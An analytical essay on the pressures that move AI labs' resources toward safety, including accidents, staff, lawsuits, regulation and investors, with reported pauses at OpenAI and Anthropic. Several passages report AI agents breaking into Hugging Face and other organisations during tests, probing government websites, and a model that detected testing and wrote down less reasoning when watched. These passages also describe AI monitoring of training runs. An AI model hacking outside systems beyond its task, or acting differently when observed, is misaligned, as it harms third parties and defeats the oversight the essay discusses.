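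An overall grade also doesn't measure whether a company keeps its promises. A lab could lose marks for replacing a strict promise with a weaker one, even if it then kept the new promise, and a lab that never promised anything would have no promise to break. A direct check would compare each release with the rules in force that day, to see whether the lab completed the tests, published the report on time and explained any exception. Under its current policy, Anthropic will do part of this by paying an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether those procedures made its models safe.

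## Pressures that move resources back to safety

A lab gives safety more staff and computing power when neglecting it starts to hurt the lab. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own training, citing safety. Accidents, employees, customers, courts, governments and investors can all make neglecting safety more damaging to a lab, though customers and investors can also punish a lab for slowing down.

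### Accidents

Before an accident, safety staff who want a delay are asking managers to weigh a possible harm against a definite launch date. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, managers had to interrupt research just to find out what had gone wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access immediately after the attack, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when the company published the post on 18 August, and restarted ten days later.

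The attack was only part of the reason. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had also found early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of its cyber abilities. If OpenAI's account is right, test results, and not only an attack, helped delay the model, which is what safety frameworks are supposed to achieve.

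OpenAI's new monitoring system uses AI models to watch other models during training and testing. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the watched models, which is only part of OpenAI's total compute. For example, if a lab uses 30 of its 100 units of compute to run models that it monitors, the monitoring takes 6 units. That is a substantial new use of compute, but it goes to supervising current models and may not support any new safety research.

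When OpenAI moved its research to more secure computing environments after the attack, it moved safety and alignment work first, while many Astra projects waited. It also expects staff to stop a training run if the monitor reports a likely serious breach and they can't rule one out within 30 minutes. Investigating the attack was comparatively cheap. Experts told Fortune that the compute probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

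The extra caution did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra in September. Outside testers had found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Before the release, they told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from an organisation that gives career advice.

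OpenAI held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The Associated Press reported a further pause in training in September, after agents had probed American government websites. Unlike the two-week pause in August, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra withheld a product that customers might otherwise have had in October.

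Other labs had similar accidents. Anthropic said on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. In August, Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. An accident that stays secret may still worry a lab's managers, but customers, courts and rival labs can't respond to it.

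Accidents at one lab don't necessarily slow the others. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI announced its August pause. But by the end of the month, Anthropic had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced its larger delay on 30 November. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and that there had been no new accident. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety work, mostly from the teams that handle pre-training, reinforcement learning and running its models, Mathur reports. The next transfer, of more than 100 people, includes some of its senior technical leaders.

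Much of their work will be on security. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and it has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing some outside software with its own. These measures protect the public from thieves who might misuse a stolen model. They also protect Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company would have a commercial reason to do some of this work even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

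Pausing a release costs more immediate revenue than postponing pre-training, because a model that hasn't started training has no customers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan, says that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If this is accurate, the pause may cost Anthropic more than postponing pre-training.

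The six-week delay appears to offset only part of Anthropic's recent speedup. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, an advance that used to take a year would take six months, or about seven and a half months with a six-week delay.

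Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before any model that advances the frontier can help with research on more capable successors. Safety and security staff can use the model during the wait, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 120 days, and each model lets researchers work 50% faster than the one before. During a wait, they keep using the old model.

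| Wait before the new model helps with capability research | Research lost over the 120 days |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% |
| 60 days | 17% |
| 90 days | 25% |

In this invented case, Anthropic's own rule hardly slows the company, while the rule it wants for everyone would slow it noticeably. This fits Amodei's argument that companies won't do enough voluntarily. It also makes the 14-day wait weak evidence that Anthropic is sacrificing much. The wait's main effect may be to give safety staff two weeks to study a model before it starts shaping the next one.

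### Employees

Labs compete for a small number of experienced researchers, many of whom could find another job within weeks. If enough of them care about safety, a lab that neglects it will have to pay more to hire and keep staff.

Amodei says he has used this deliberately. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He describes this as part of a "race to the top", in which a lab's good example puts pressure on its competitors.

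In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi likes the method but warns that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead competitors about what matters to recruits. Amodei doesn't say how much money or compute any competitor moved as a result.

Employees can also resign publicly. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 after more than three years and published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the company fixes dangers only after they appear, and that AI labs work with far less backup and rigour than nuclear engineers or the aviation industry. He thought he should have stayed to change this, but said the company moved so fast that it was nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. A resignation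 deprives the lab of an experienced person, but it also removes someone who would have objected to the next launch.

Worry among senior staff does not by itself slow a lab. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that the company could build models that reason. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in the prospect of machines meaningfully smarter than people and wondering how to alert others, but OpenAI went on to build the models.

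Employees who doubt that their lab can slow down alone may turn to governments. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter sought preparation for a slowdown and did not ask any company to stop work. People were still arguing over whether such preparation made sense when the details of the Hugging Face attack came out. Many then became far more alarmed, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

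The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra achieved the most. They worked at OpenAI and objected to a particular model, and the company stopped its release. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after several accidents, so the same objections might have failed a year earlier.

### Customers and courts

Business customers have reason to care who runs safety at a company whose software they plan to use for years. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* argued that they had to weigh the turnover in OpenAI's safety and infrastructure leadership against the option of buying from Anthropic. It named no customer that had switched for this reason. Even a customer that did switch might have been worried about reliability rather than harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was the victim of a test that involved no customers.

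A lawsuit can make a lab pay for harm that its other customers never notice. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that OpenAI had cut short GPT-4o's safety testing so that it could launch ahead of a Google announcement. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. About a week after the suit, it said it would introduce parental controls. The timing suggests that the suit, or the publicity around it, sped up the change, but OpenAI may already have been working on the controls.

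Lawsuits like this one affect a lab's choices even before a verdict. Lawyers can demand internal messages about why a test was short, and managers who know that will hesitate to overrule a safety reviewer in writing. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and made the company's culture an issue in the case.

Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care, and judges and juries often look at what similar companies do to decide whether a company met that standard. If every lab tests for a week, any one of them can argue that it followed normal practice, though a court may still decide that the whole industry was careless. If one large lab monitors all its agents and stays in business, its competitors will find it harder to claim that monitoring is impractical. A safeguard that Anthropic or OpenAI adopts voluntarily could therefore become evidence against a lab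 that lacks it.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips used to train these models, has cited civil and criminal liability as a check on labs with rogue agents. He called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". He also has a financial interest, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if labs slowed down.

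Amodei thinks that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety on its own. He opposes any federal law that would protect a company from lawsuits merely because it complied with AI regulations. thezvi agrees on both points. Lawsuits work much better for a case like Raine, which involves one family and one company, than for a disaster affecting millions of people.

### Governments

Governments can order delays, but by December 2026 most of what they had obtained from American labs was either voluntary or about paperwork.

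| Measure | Legally binding? | What it can make a lab do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Yes | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models, give regulators information, and restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents |
| White House Accord | No | Nothing by force of law; signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors |
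| Amodei's proposals | Not unless Congress enacts them | Undergo outside tests and audits, wait before using new models for research, and obey orders to block a model |

Of these measures, the EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, far more than several weeks of extra testing would cost. But the Act's power over a model depends on the model's connection to the European market, so a lab could still train one elsewhere and use it internally.

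SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about $2 million an hour on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine would equal about half an hour of that spending. The law may have more effect through publicity, since critics and plaintiffs can cite the specific commitment a company broke in its own published framework. Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit.

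Companies can also write one document for the law and another for themselves. thezvi points out that Anthropic produced a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. He doubts lawmakers can specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. Independent auditors would help only if they could reject a bad report and the company then had to act on the rejection.

No court can enforce the White House Accord, though Trump called it morally binding. In it, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Nvidia promised in September to "self-police", as Tom's Hardware puts it. The accord may still move some resources to safety, because companies have to pay auditors and a board committee may ask for better tests. A signatory that missed the deadlines would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which matters to companies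 that want government contracts.

Amodei's proposals are the only ones in the table designed to limit the speed of AI research directly. Under them, regulators could stop a lab from training a model, using it internally, or selling it if its capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws.

### Investors

Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in November in the largest initial public offering on record. Before the sale, it warned investors that safety competed with model development for resources. People who bought shares knowing this may accept some safety spending, but they also expect regular new models.

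Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution. They may have seen the delay as a sign of careful management, or thought six weeks too short to matter. The rise may also have had nothing to do with the delay, since the company had been public for only 11 days and its price could easily have swung on other news. A delay that lost Anthropic a large contract would be a better test of how investors respond to caution.

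Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its managers some protection. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, so they can defend a delay without proving that it will pay off financially. But the law does not specify how much weight they must give safety, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

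### Self-interest and the labs' answers

A lab with a leading model can benefit from rules that make its competitors' work harder. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, similarly criticized Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam argued that regulating labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and keep others out, and that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce them.

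The complaint is stronger for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. A $50 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a $50 billion company but 10% of the revenue of a $500 million one. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier has nearly the opposite effect, because it slows whoever is ahead while a company further behind can keep using its best model and catch up. Anthropic's support for that rule is therefore harder to explain as a plan to protect its lead, though any rule could become a barrier if officials later applied it to smaller companies.

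Albergotti concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), from long experience of corporate claims, that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Their sincerity doesn't show whether the policy is good. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried and considers this a reason to criticise them. He argues that if people who fear AI are building it, everyone else will think it acceptable to build it too.

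Amodei answers that a lab at the frontier can show others what responsible development looks like. He considers a complete halt impractical and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to recognise when to stop. The newsletter also argues that Anthropic has started two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place.

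Anthropic's decision to delay a chatbot in 2022 is good evidence both that it has sometimes given up money for caution and that its restraint did not hold back a competitor. The chatbot was ready to release that summer, but Anthropic kept testing it because Amodei feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race started anyway. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

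In September, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a common slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model because of safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The delay supports his position somewhat, because it shows a company acting without a law or an agreement. But it doesn't show what Meta would do if waiting meant losing hundreds of millions of users. Amodei argues that even if most labs kept to safety standards, one that didn't could endanger everyone.

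### When a rival keeps going

When Anthropic announced its delay, Google, a strong competitor, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Anthropic waited anyway, so a lab can show some restraint even when a rival refuses to join in, at least for six weeks. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January. That would be harder if Google had won Anthropic's customers by then.

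Suppose a six-week delay costs a lab $200 million if its rivals also wait, but $1 billion if one of them releases a better model. The delay makes a serious accident ten percentage points less likely, and an accident would cost the lab $5 billion, so waiting saves it $500 million on average. The lab therefore waits only if its rivals do. If victims of an accident could also win $6 billion from the lab in court, waiting would save it $1.1 billion on average, and it would wait whatever its rivals did.

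A rival's haste doesn't reduce what a lab loses from its own accident, or most of the damages a court might award. These two pressures should therefore stay fairly strong even if a rival doesn't slow down, although managers may think less about an accident after a year without another. Customers and investors are less dependable, because they may approve of caution while the lab is ahead but leave or sell their shares when a competitor offers something better.

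Employees could push resources toward safety or away from it. A researcher who threatens to resign over safety has more influence if another careful lab is hiring than if every alternative is worse. A lab that slows down when others don't may attract people who care about safety but lose those who want to work on the most capable model.

A rival covered by a binding law can't refuse to slow down, but the law doesn't cover rivals in other countries. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait slowed American research by a quarter. If Chinese labs were six months behind and kept advancing at the old American pace, they would catch up in two years. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He has asked Congress to pass three bills for that purpose.
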